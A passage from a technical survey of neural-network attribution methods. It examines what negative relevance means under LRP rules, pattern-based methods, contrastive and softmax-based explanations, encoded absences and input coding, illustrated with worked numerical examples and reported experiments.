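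They attribute this stability to the covariance, which doesn't change when we add a constant to the inputs. This argument holds exactly for the linear pattern but not for $a_+$, whose formula combines averages over active inputs with the average of $y$ over all inputs. Suppose $y$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the inputs are $(y, 0)$ and the weights are (1, −1). The pattern is then (1, 0). Adding 1 to both inputs leaves $y$ unchanged, but re-estimating the pattern gives (1.6, 0.6), and the second input receives a share of −0.6 even though it never varies. Mayor-Torres and colleagues give a version of the formula that averages $y$ over active inputs only, which would avoid this.

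### Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients

PatternAttribution also fails where a network's output has stopped changing. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, showed this with a network that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$ from the two noisy inputs, where $z$ is the hidden signal. The output rises with $z$ until $z = 1$, then stays at 1. Beyond that point, the hidden neuron is inactive, so both inputs receive zero relevance even though the output is at its maximum.

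Their remedy combines patterns with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar x$ to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar x_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k} g_i\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ are evenly spaced points on that line, and $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to input $i$, except that the backward pass uses the products of weights and patterns. The output still changes at some points on the line, so the informative input keeps its relevance. Schwarzenberg and Castle repeated the patch test on 50,000 ImageNet images, and their method produced a steeper fall than nine others, including PatternAttribution. They cautioned that some of those methods have adjustable settings, and that researchers dispute whether the patch test is a good measure.

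The combination brings back some of the noise. Schwarzenberg and Castle show that, for a linear model, their method multiplies each Integrated Gradients score by the pattern entry. With a baseline of zero, the points (4, 3) and (−2, −3) from the two-input example then have relevances of (4, 0) and (−2, 0), although $y$ is 1 for both and PatternAttribution gives both (1, 0). The noise-only input correctly gets zero, but noise can again make the informative input's relevance negative.

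### Patterns within a single layer

Recent applications often keep the pattern but drop the propagation. They fit the pattern in one layer, directly to a label, so errors can't build up across layers. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) does this for concept vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activations that represent something people can name, such as a bird's wing. Researchers usually use a linear classifier's weights as the concept vector and measure how the network's output changes along it. But those weights also cancel noise, which can give the measured effect the wrong sign.

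Pahde and colleagues tested this with synthetic birds whose class depended on a single body part, so the networks had to use that part. In VGG-16, noise in the classifier's weights made the measured effect of some wings negative. Pattern-based vectors gave the correct result for every class in VGG-16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18, whereas vectors based on the classifier's weights did so only in ResNet-18. Pahde and colleagues still consider the classifier's weights better for deciding whether a concept is present.

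*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a family of directions that varies gradually from the filter to the pattern. On Waterbirds, an image dataset with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the directions got closer to the pattern.

The filter and the pattern can differ greatly in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared them for 150 linear classifiers, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine similarity between filter and pattern was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. They also trained each classifier on five overlapping parts of the data and compared the two least similar versions. The median similarity between these versions was 0.82 and 0.84 for the filters in the two models, and 0.99 for the patterns in both. Patterns have to come from data, but in these models they depended less on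 the particular examples than the filters did.

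## The view that the sign has meaning only relative to an alternative

PatternNet and PatternAttribution change how a score moves down through the network, but they still start from one class's output, as LRP usually does. A classifier with several classes doesn't use any logit on its own. It turns all of them into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

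where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Some researchers therefore argue that a negative score means little until we say which alternative it refers to.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, "cat" and "dog", and two regions of a photograph affect its logits. The ear adds 2 to "cat" and 5 to "dog", while the eyes add 4 to "cat" and nothing to "dog". The logits are 6 and 5, so the probability of "cat" is 0.73. Under the basic rule, the ear has a relevance of +2 for "cat". But without the ear, the logits would be 4 and 0, and the probability of "cat" would be 0.98. The ear makes "cat" less likely because it raises the "dog" logit more.

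### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this into a general argument. They add an arbitrary function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit. The probabilities stay the same because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

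But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$. Under the basic rule, which amounts to gradient times input, the relevance of input $i$ changes by $x_i\,\partial g/\partial x_i$. A suitable $g$ can therefore give any nonzero input either sign. In the example, $g$ can depend on the ear alone:

| Added to both logits when the ear is present | Ear's relevance for "cat" | Ear's relevance for "dog" | Logits | Probability of "cat" |
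|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 6, 5 | 0.73 |
| −3.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.73 |
| −6 | −4 | −1 | 0, −1 | 0.73 |

These three classifiers give the same probabilities for every image. Yet the ear counts in favor of both classes in the first, against "cat" in the second, and against both in the third. Only the difference between the ear's two relevances, −3, is the same in all three. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

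Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then used Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients, to locate a football. The heatmap for the logit moved to the top left corner, while the heatmap for the probability stayed on the ball. They say the argument extends easily to LRP, but they tested only Grad-CAM.

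Lerma and Lucas altered their network on purpose, but ordinary training doesn't rule out such shifts, because the prediction error doesn't depend on $g$. A penalty on large weights favours some shifts over others, though, and in the example it would favour the second row, where the ear's two contributions are smallest overall. With many classes, such a penalty pushes the sum of each final-layer feature's contributions to all the logits towards zero. A positive contribution then means that the feature supports that class more than the average class, which may not be the class's closest rival.

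This doesn't make the relevance of a logit false, because the ear does add 2 to "cat" in the first classifier. Logit gradients also often look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this may be because the gradients describe how typical an image is of a class. When they trained an 18-layer network so that its logits matched the distribution of real images more closely, its gradients became more informative, although its accuracy on a 100-class dataset fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. If they are right, negative relevance can mean that a feature is untypical of cats, but the feature may still favour "cat" over "dog" if it is even less typical of dogs.

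The argument also doesn't apply to models with a single output, such as the network that estimates age from brain scans, because adding $g$ to that output would change the estimate.

### Explaining the difference between two logits

The simplest remedy is to explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. For "cat" minus "dog", the basic rule gives the ear −3 and the eyes +4, which add up to the difference of 1. Any $g$ cancels in the subtraction, and a difference of zero is now the decision threshold between the two classes.

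Negative relevance now means that a region favoured "dog" over "cat". The sign depends on the alternative. If the classifier also had a class "rabbit" and the ear added nothing to it, the ear's relevance for "cat" minus "rabbit" would be +2. With a thousand classes, a method must specify how much weight each alternative gets.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, proposed contrastive LRP mainly because z-plus heatmaps for different classes look almost the same. Their method has three steps:

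1. Propagate the target class's logit down to the pixels, using the z-plus rule in all layers but the first. This gives a heatmap $R$.
2. Propagate the same amount of relevance from an opposing concept, which gives a second heatmap, $R_{\text{dual}}$.
3. Subtract the second heatmap from the first and replace all negative values with zero: $\max(0,\, R - R_{\text{dual}})$.

Gu and colleagues tried two opposing concepts. The first, CLRP1, divides the target's logit evenly among all the other classes. In the cat example, the first heatmap gives 2 to the ear and 4 to the eyes. The second heatmap starts with 6 at "dog" and gives all of it to the ear. Subtracting the second from the first gives −4 for the ear and +4 for the eyes. The last step changes the ear's −4 to 0 and leaves the eyes at 4.

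The second version, CLRP2, reverses the signs of the target's weights in the last layer, so the second heatmap comes from the features that count against the target. For the neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3, the first heatmap is (1.6, 0.4, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 2). Their difference is (1.6, 0.4, −2). This is the alpha-beta formula with both parameters set to 1, and it breaks conservation because the result adds up to zero. The negative values refer only to features with negative weights for the target class, not to another class.

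Both versions start with equal amounts of positive and negative relevance. If the lower layers conserve relevance, every heatmap contains as much evidence against the class as for it before the last step. This can give a region the wrong sign. Suppose the ear and the eyes add 2 and 1 to "cat", but 5 and 4 to "dog". Each region adds 3 more to "dog" than to "cat". CLRP1 divides the cat's logit of 3 into 2 for the ear and 1 for the eyes, and divides the same 3 for "dog" into 1.67 and 1.33. The ear ends up with 2 − 1.67 = +0.33 for "cat", because it provides a larger share of the cat's logit than of the dog's.

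Gu and colleagues tested their heatmaps on 50,000 ImageNet images. In pictures of zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals whichever class it explained, while the contrastive versions highlighted the right one. They also covered the highest-scoring spot in each image with an average patch of 9 by 9 pixels and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell. In the AlexNet classifier, the average drop was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 for CLRP1. The drops were closer together in VGG-16, at 0.371 for LRP, 0.384 for CLRP1 and 0.391 for CLRP2.

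Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, did better than all of them in VGG-16, with 0.448. Gu and colleagues say its heatmaps cannot distinguish classes. Success on the patch test therefore seems to depend more on finding the most prominent object than on telling classes apart.

### Weighting the alternatives by their probability

CLRP1 penalises every other class equally, whether or not the image resembles it. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that this can cancel a feature that really does support the target. They replaced the starting relevances with the gradient of the target's probability with respect to each logit:

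$$R_t = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad R_n = -p_t\,p_n \quad \text{for every other class } n$$

These values also add up to zero, because the other classes' probabilities add up to $1 - p_t$. If "cat", "dog" and "car" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the starting relevances for "cat" are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The penalty from "dog" is three times the penalty from "car", whereas CLRP1 would make them equal. With two classes, the methods differ only in scale.

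Before the final step, a negative value means that a region received more relevance from the likely rivals than from the target. But Iwana and colleagues also use the z-plus rule and set negative values to zero, so their published heatmaps show only the regions that received more relevance from the target.

Their most telling test used the second most probable class for each image. With ordinary LRP, covering the spot with the highest relevance for that class made the class more likely. The spot usually belonged to the main object, so it behaved like the dog-like ear that has positive relevance for "cat". At every patch size, covering the spot with the highest relevance under the softmax-gradient method lowered the probability more than covering the spot found with any other method. For the correct class, the softmax-gradient method beat the other LRP methods but did slightly worse than Guided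 Grad-CAM, a combination of two gradient methods, with patches of 5 by 5 pixels or more. It also did poorly when the object filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it.

Subtracting one heatmap from another can show only the class information that survives propagation. If propagation has made two z-plus heatmaps nearly identical, their difference is tiny, and rescaling it for display doesn't restore the lost detail.

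### Tests that keep the negative values

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, applied the same weighting to gradient-based explanations. If $\phi^c$ is the explanation of the logit of class $c$, their contrastive explanation of class $t$ is

$$\phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

For most gradient-based methods, this is proportional to an explanation of the probability itself. The chain rule shows why:

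$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1-p_t)\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq t}\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\,\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1, so a shift of all the logits cancels here too. Multiplying by the input gives the corresponding result for the basic rule. A negative value then means that slightly scaling up a feature's present value would lower the class's probability.

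Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments and largely confirmed the results, although they had to correct an equation and their heatmaps had much larger negative areas. In one test of negative values, they took bird photographs that VGG-16 classified ambiguously, blurred everything except the regions with negative scores for a class, and measured that class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. They left the same number of pixels unblurred for each method.

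For the second most probable class, this share was 0.288 in the original photographs. With Grad-CAM on the logit, keeping only the negative regions raised it to 0.402, although regions that count against a class should lower it. With the contrastive version, the share fell to 0.199. Keeping only the positive regions gave 0.461 with Grad-CAM on the logit and 0.759 with the contrastive version. Blurring most of a photograph removes information and may by itself move the share towards one half, which could explain the rise to 0.402 but not the fall to 0.199. The result supports the contrastive sign, but the evidence comes from Grad-CAM and two related methods, not from LRP.

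Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, also blame the use of logits for unspecific heatmaps, but they don't subtract. Their method, explained in the first version of the paper, *Now you see me!*, applies a softmax to the scores that different classes give to the same pixel, and keeps the pixel only if the target's share is clearly above chance. They report improvements of up to a factor of two across 18 explanation methods and 7 network architectures.

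If a pixel scored 0.2 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", the cat's share would be about 0.05, and the pixel would be blank in the cat's heatmap. Evidence for another class therefore disappears instead of becoming negative. But features that several similar classes share, such as the keys that support both "notebook" and "keyboard", can remain, whereas subtraction would cancel them. In grids of four photographs, the share of gradient times input that fell on the correct photograph rose from 0.40 to 0.56 in ResNet-50.

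The question is less settled for language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains only logits and notes that this misses suppressive mechanisms, such as the "negative name mover heads" that earlier research found in a name-completion task. It leaves explaining probabilities to future work.

### Evidence that is missing from the image

Comparing classes doesn't help when the evidence is a feature's absence. Suppose the logit for "Irish setter" gains 5 from a reddish coat and loses 2 if the dog has a spaniel's snout. In a photograph of a setter, the snout detector is inactive, so it contributes zero and the basic rule gives it zero relevance. Subtracting the spaniel's heatmap doesn't change this, because the inactive detector has zero relevance for both classes. The coat gets all 5 points, although the setter would have scored only 3 with a spaniel's snout.

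A different reference input would change the answer. If we compared the setter with the same dog with a spaniel's snout, the absence of the spaniel's snout would have a relevance of +2. Blank pixels in Bach and colleagues' digits could represent missing strokes, but no particular pixel in an ordinary photograph represents a missing snout.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in the image $x$ and 0 if it isn't. A neuron $f$ encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of that image, if

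$$f([x,\, C = 1]) < f([x,\, C = 0])$$

A negative weight from a detector of the concept and a source of positive activation, such as another concept or a bias, are enough to build such a neuron. The definition is broad enough to also cover a neuron that subtracts a noise measurement, since increasing that measurement lowers the neuron's total when everything else stays fixed.

Hesse and colleagues find encoded absences by computing the explanation for a class on images of other classes, a method they call non-target attribution. In a photograph of a spaniel, the snout is present and gets a relevance of −2 for "Irish setter". The negative relevance that shows what the setter class excludes therefore appears on images of spaniels.

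They demonstrated this with a small network that sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. Each image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, and their number was unrelated to the class. After training, the output for "no green pixel" had positive weights for red and blue and a negative weight for green. On images without green, its heatmap highlighted only the other colours, which can't explain the decision because both classes contain them. On images with a green pixel, the heatmap for the same output showed that pixel as negative. Adding a green pixel to images of the "no green pixel" class lowered this output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average.

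The experiment used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, not LRP, but in this network the result also holds for LRP's basic rule. Because the network has ReLUs and no biases, the gradient is constant along the path from the black baseline to the image, so Integrated Gradients and the basic rule both equal gradient times input. The z-plus rule would leave out the negative connection that matters most here.

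The red and blue pixels received negative scores for the other output, "green pixel", even though they carry no information about the class. The network had no biases, so it probably used the fairly constant number of red and blue pixels as a threshold that the green pixel had to overcome. The negative scores are correct in that these pixels inhibited the output, but they are not evidence that no green pixel was present.

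### Encoded absences in larger networks

Hesse and colleagues then looked for the same effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. Some patches were random, and others came from the image regions that had activated the channel most or least. The table gives the mean activation afterwards:

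| Network | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 2.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

All 512 channels in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 responded differently to the least activating patches than to random patches, so the least activating patches did more than cover up part of the image. Almost any neuron with negative weights can satisfy the definition, which makes these figures less surprising than they look. Some of the inhibiting patches made sense. For example, a channel important for "Border Collie" responded least to parts of similar dogs, such as Leonbergers. But Hesse and colleagues chose the displayed patches by hand, and other patches for the same channels showed unrelated things.

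Hesse and colleagues also tested whether the inhibition changes predictions. Pasting eight least activating patches into correctly classified images changed ResNet-50's prediction in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But such patches can also introduce evidence for another class. When every neuron's activation was prevented from rising, so that the patches could only suppress activations, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, against 3.5% for random patches. Inhibition still had an effect, but most of the original 84% depended on activations that rose.

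Their experiment with skin lesions shows the practical cost of overlooking absences. They trained a network on images in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colourful patch beside it. A common remedy penalises any relevance that the patch receives for the correct class during training. Hesse and colleagues call this presence debiasing. They compared it with a penalty that also covers the patch's relevance for "malignant" on the same benign images:

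| Training | Accuracy, same bias | Accuracy, inverted bias | Accuracy, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

With the bias inverted, only malignant lesions had a patch. After presence debiasing, the network recognised 17% of them, because the patch still lowered the malignant logit. When the higher logit decides the class, lowering "malignant" by 3 has the same effect as raising "benign" by 3. This makes single logits ambiguous, and it also means that with a penalty on one logit, the patch can still affect the decision through the other. Penalising both logits raised the share recognised to 43%. Accuracy without patches then matched the 0.81 of a network trained on unbiased images, but accuracy under inverted bias was 0.59, which suggests that some of the shortcut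 remained.

Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative score on an image of another class doesn't prove an encoded absence. Gradient-based scores are noisy, and an encoded absence is defined by what happens when the concept is added or removed, which a heatmap only approximates. In their results, malignant images without any colourful patch already had an average negative attribution of 927 for the malignant output. Inserting the patch raised it to 1,469 and lowered the output from −0.06 to −0.73. Almost two thirds of the negative attribution was there before the patch and so had other causes, which is why the direct evidence of an encoded absence is the drop in the output.

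## Whether the sign comes from the model or from the propagation rule

Hesse and colleagues could check a negative score by pasting a patch into the image and measuring the output, but most people who look at a heatmap have only the scores. The basic and z-plus rules can give the same input opposite signs, as in the example with hidden neurons A and B. A smaller network with two inputs shows where between these two rules the sign changes.

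### How the gamma rule can change a sign

Let both inputs be 1. The hidden ReLU neurons compute

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 2, \qquad h_2 = -x_1 + 2x_2 = 1$$

and the output is $h_1 - h_2 = 1$. The second input raises the output through $h_1$ and lowers it through $h_2$. Under the basic rule, it gets +1 along the first path and −2 along the second, so its relevance is −1. The first input gets 2. The z-plus rule ignores $h_2$, which lowers the output, and gives each input 0.5.

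Under the gamma rule, the hidden neurons receive $2(1+\gamma)/(1+2\gamma)$ and $-1/(1+2\gamma)$. The second input gets half of what $h_1$ has, plus a share of $2(1+\gamma)/(1+2\gamma)$ of what $h_2$ has:

$$R_2 = \frac{1+\gamma}{1+2\gamma} - \frac{2(1+\gamma)}{(1+2\gamma)^2} = \frac{(1+\gamma)(2\gamma-1)}{(1+2\gamma)^2}$$

This is negative when $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and positive when it is above.

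| Rule | $x_2$ through $h_1$ | $x_2$ through $h_2$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Relevance of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (γ = 0) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| γ = 0.25 | 0.83 | −1.11 | −0.28 | 1.28 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| γ = 1 | 0.67 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| γ = 10 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Z-plus | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These are ordinary settings. Montavon's castle heatmap used $\gamma = 0.25$ in the lower layers, and Sixt and Landgraf tested $\gamma = 1$.

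The network's weights determine the direction of each path's effect, so the path through $h_1$ never becomes negative and the path through $h_2$ never becomes positive. The rule changes only how much each path counts, but this can change the sign of their sum. By contrast, the first input raises $h_1$ and inhibits $h_2$, so both of its paths raise the output, and its relevance is positive under every rule in the table.

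Changing the inputs doesn't reveal which sign is correct. As we lower the second input to zero, the output rises to 1.5 when the input reaches 0.5 and $h_2$ becomes inactive, then falls back to its original value of 1 as $h_1$ drops to 1. The basic rule's −1 correctly describes small changes to this input, but removing it entirely doesn't change the output. Setting the first input to zero instead lowers the output from 1 to −1. The two removals therefore have effects of 0 and 2, which add up to 2, so no rule that conserves the score of 1 can match both.

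The sign of an input's relevance under the gamma rule also depends on how the network is built. As long as both hidden neurons are active, this network computes $2x_1 - x_2$, and so does a single neuron with weights 2 and −1. In the single neuron, the gamma rule gives the second input $-1/(1+2\gamma)$, which is negative for every $\gamma$. The basic rule gives the same relevance in both networks because their gradients are the same. Kindermans and colleagues mention implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with equal outputs for all inputs should get identical explanations.

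### How the coding of the input changes the sign

Even under the basic rule, which has no parameter that could flip a sign, the sign of a pixel's relevance depends on which input value counts as zero. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a weight of 3, so its relevance is +0.6. If we subtract 0.5 from every pixel, this one becomes −0.3, and the neuron needs an additional bias of 1.5 to offset the change in this pixel. With the bias adjusted, the prediction stays the same, but the pixel's relevance is now −0.9.

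Both numbers are correct, because the pixel raised the total by 0.6 compared with a black pixel and lowered it by 0.9 compared with a mid-grey one. Bach and colleagues relied on this dependence on the comparison pixel when they coded blank pixels as −1.

Kindermans and colleagues compare two digit classifiers that use different pixel codings. Both have three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and an accuracy of 98.3%. They also derive the general case, in which we add a fixed vector $m$ to every input. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ keeps the same total if we change its bias to $b - w^\top m$. All later activations and the gradient then stay the same, but gradient times input changes by the gradient times $m$.

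They then used the shift to fake an explanation. They drew a cat, treated the drawing as the heatmap $\hat{s}$ that they wanted for one image of a digit, and solved for the shift that produces it:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla f(x)} - x$$

They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps from the basic rule, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with either a zero or a black baseline, but not in the heatmap from PatternAttribution.

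By "LRP", Kindermans and colleagues mean the basic rule, and their result doesn't extend to every LRP rule. The pixel-range rule, for example, divides relevance in proportion to

$$w_i^+(x_i - l_i) + w_i^-(x_i - h_i)$$

where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest possible values of the pixel, and $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ are the positive and negative parts of its weight. A shift changes $x_i$, $l_i$ and $h_i$ equally and cancels. The example pixel gets 3 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.6 in the first coding and 3 × (−0.3 + 0.5) = 0.6 in the second. But neither term can ever be negative, so a pixel can only inherit its sign from the neurons above. The rule avoids the dependence on coding by no longer recording whether the pixel itself raised or lowered a neuron's total.

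Faking the cat requires control over the preprocessing, which an honest researcher wouldn't abuse. The ordinary pixel example is more worrying in practice, because a reader can't interpret a blue pixel without knowing which brightness the network receives as zero. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data before computing explanations, but they concede that this only undoes shifts of a known kind.

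### Negative relevance as low influence

In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) tried to give the sign a clearer meaning by changing how relevance moves through the network. They started from a problem with the alpha-beta rule. A strongly active neuron usually makes large positive and negative contributions to many neurons above it, so it collects a lot of relevance of both signs, which mostly cancels. When they propagated the positive and negative parts separately for a photograph of a dog, both landed on the same areas of the dog. After they combined the two parts, only scattered pixels of positive and negative relevance remained, often right next to each other.

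Their method discards direction and then introduces a new kind of negative score:

1. In the layer below the output, take the absolute value of every neuron's relevance and rescale the results so that they still add up to the score.
2. In each layer below, divide a neuron's relevance over its positive contributions, as the z-plus rule does. Then hand out an additional amount over its negative contributions, also as positive relevance. This amount is the neuron's relevance times the share of negative contributions in the absolute total.
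3. Subtract the additional amount in equal parts from all active neurons in the layer, which restores the original sum.

They use the pixel-range rule for the last step to the image.

For the neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3 and a relevance of 2, the positive contributions get 1.6 and 0.4, and the negative one gets 2 × 3/8 = 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 from each leaves 1.35, 0.15 and 0.5, so the inhibiting input has positive relevance. If the second contribution were only 0.2, the results would be about 1.63, −0.18 and 0.56. The second input would then be the only one with negative relevance, even though it supports the neuron, because its support is weak.

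Nam and colleagues deliberately use negative relevance to mean "irrelevant", because they judge a neuron's importance by the size of its contribution, not its direction. Their tests suit that definition. In one, they compared heatmaps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, counting pixels with positive relevance as object and the rest as background. Their method classified 79.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.0% for the alpha-beta rule with alpha = 2 and beta = 1, and 66.4% for gradient times input. In another, they set as many as 4,000 of the pixels with the most negative relevance to zero, which hardly changed the networks' accuracy.

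The method gives negative relevance a consistent meaning, but not the one Bach and colleagues intended. A blue pixel no longer marks evidence against the class, and such evidence may well be red. The sign also comes more directly from the rule than in any method discussed so far, because the third step creates it by subtraction. Agreement with object outlines can't justify that subtraction, because a network may rely on the background.

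### Splitting the network into two positive parts

Another approach separates positive and negative influence before propagating anything. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a ReLU network as the difference $f = g - h$ of two networks with no negative weights. Both $g$ and $h$ are convex and can only rise when their inputs rise. The construction depends on the identity

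$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

Each neuron becomes a pair of values whose difference is its original activation. A positive weight connects values of the same kind, and a negative weight connects the positive value of one neuron with the negative value of another, so no terms can cancel within $g$ or within $h$.

In the two-input example, $g$ is 3 and $h$ is 2. Zimmermann and Loho's method, SplitLRP, starts from the output of $g$ and propagates it with essentially the basic rule. This produces two relevances for each input, $R^+$ on the positive side and $R^-$ on the negative side. They also report the difference $R^+ - R^-$, and interpret $R^+$ as evidence for the prediction and $R^-$ as evidence against it. They describe this interpretation as an intuition and don't derive it.

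The example shows why it needs more support. The original inputs must also be split, and any pair of values with the right difference will work, as Zimmermann and Loho point out. We can write each input of 1 as $(1 + c) - c$. The second input then gets $R^+ = 1 + c$ and $R^- = 2c$, so its combined relevance is $1 - c$. This is 1 when $c = 0$, 0 when $c = 1$ and −1 when $c = 2$, although the network and the input are the same in all three cases.

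SplitLRP also explains only $g$, even though $h$ is equally part of the score. With $c = 0$, propagating the output of $g$ assigns the inputs relevances of 2 and 1, and propagating the output of $h$ in the same way assigns them 0 and 2. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 2 and −1, the same result as the basic rule, so in this example the information about opposing evidence was in $h$.

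The experiments don't test the sign. In the main results for two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, SplitLRP used only $R^+$ and took absolute values. Its highest-scoring point lay on the object in 87% of VGG16's test images, compared with at most 68% for the gamma rule. But in both networks, removing its highest-scoring pixels lowered the class score less than removing random pixels. Zimmermann and Loho obtained much better results with a related method that builds on class activation maps.

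They had more success when they built the distinction into the model. They trained digit classifiers as a difference of two convex networks and gave the second one an inverted image, in which blank areas are bright. The gradient of the first network then highlighted strokes that were present, and the gradient of the second highlighted missing ones. The meaning of the two parts is easier to defend here because they receive different inputs. But a user who already has a trained classifier would have to train a new one to apply this method.

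### Gradients and relevance as two flows

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the most exact account of where a sign comes from, describing backward propagation as a game between a positive and a negative player. A token starts at the output on the positive player's turn and moves down one layer at a time. The player whose turn it is continues at an active neuron and stops at an inactive one. The token is more likely to follow weights of larger magnitude. The turn stays with the same player when the token follows a positive weight and passes to the opponent when it follows a negative one.

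For each input, the game yields two non-negative flows, one arriving on the positive player's turn and the other on the negative player's, both corrected for the size of the weights along the way. The paper proves that their difference equals the gradient. A path therefore counts as positive if it crosses an even number of negative weights and as negative if it crosses an odd number. This extends the double negative in Bach and colleagues' rule to any number of layers.

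In the two-input network, the first input has flows of 2 and 0. One of its paths has no negative weights and the other has two. The second input has flows of 1 and 2. Since both inputs are 1, subtracting each input's second flow from its first gives its relevance under the basic rule, which is 2 for the first input and −1 for the second.

A second game, in which the players also choose where the token goes, reproduces the alpha-beta rule. Relevance is again the difference between two non-negative flows, multiplied by the score. If the inputs are non-negative, each path has the same sign as in the first game, and only the amounts differ. With alpha = 2 and beta = 1, applied exactly as the formula is written, both flows into the second input are 2, so its relevance is zero. The theorem doesn't cover the gamma rule, but the earlier table shows the same pattern. The rule therefore changes how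 much each path counts, while the network determines whether it counts for or against the output.

If all of an input's active paths have the same sign, these rules can't give its relevance opposite signs, though z-plus may assign zero. If an input has paths of both signs, which is likely for a pixel in a deep network, the sign of its relevance depends on the rule. The net relevance also doesn't show how much cancelled, since flows of +1 and −2 sum to −1, and so do flows of +100 and −101.

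The paper provides evidence that such differences matter. It compared trained networks with randomised ones by their heatmaps and by the distribution of paths the token takes. On ViT-B/16, an image Transformer, the alpha-beta heatmaps kept some of their structure after full randomisation (rank correlation 0.454), but the path distributions differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks. Networks can therefore produce similar heatmaps by very different calculations.

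The paper acknowledges that the architecture doesn't determine a single game, and that other games may give other insights. The theorem shows that gradients and alpha-beta relevances have a common form, but it can't show which amounts are right.

Binder and colleagues found a related limit in their analysis of value bounds. Starting from a relevance of 1, the total negative relevance under the alpha-beta rule can't exceed

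$$2^{t-1}\,\beta\,(1+\beta)^{t-1}$$

after $t$ layers. With $\beta = 1$, this is 1 after one layer, 4 after two and 16 after three. The bound depends on $\beta$ and on the depth of the network, but not on the size of the weights. A map that is mostly blue may therefore reflect the setting and the depth as much as the network's evidence.

### How normalisation and attention affect the sign

Transformers add two operations that the rules for ReLU layers don't cover. Normalisation rescales the features of each token (a word, part of a word or image patch). Attention then updates each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Both operations are nonlinear, so they need extra rules, which can create or remove negative relevance.

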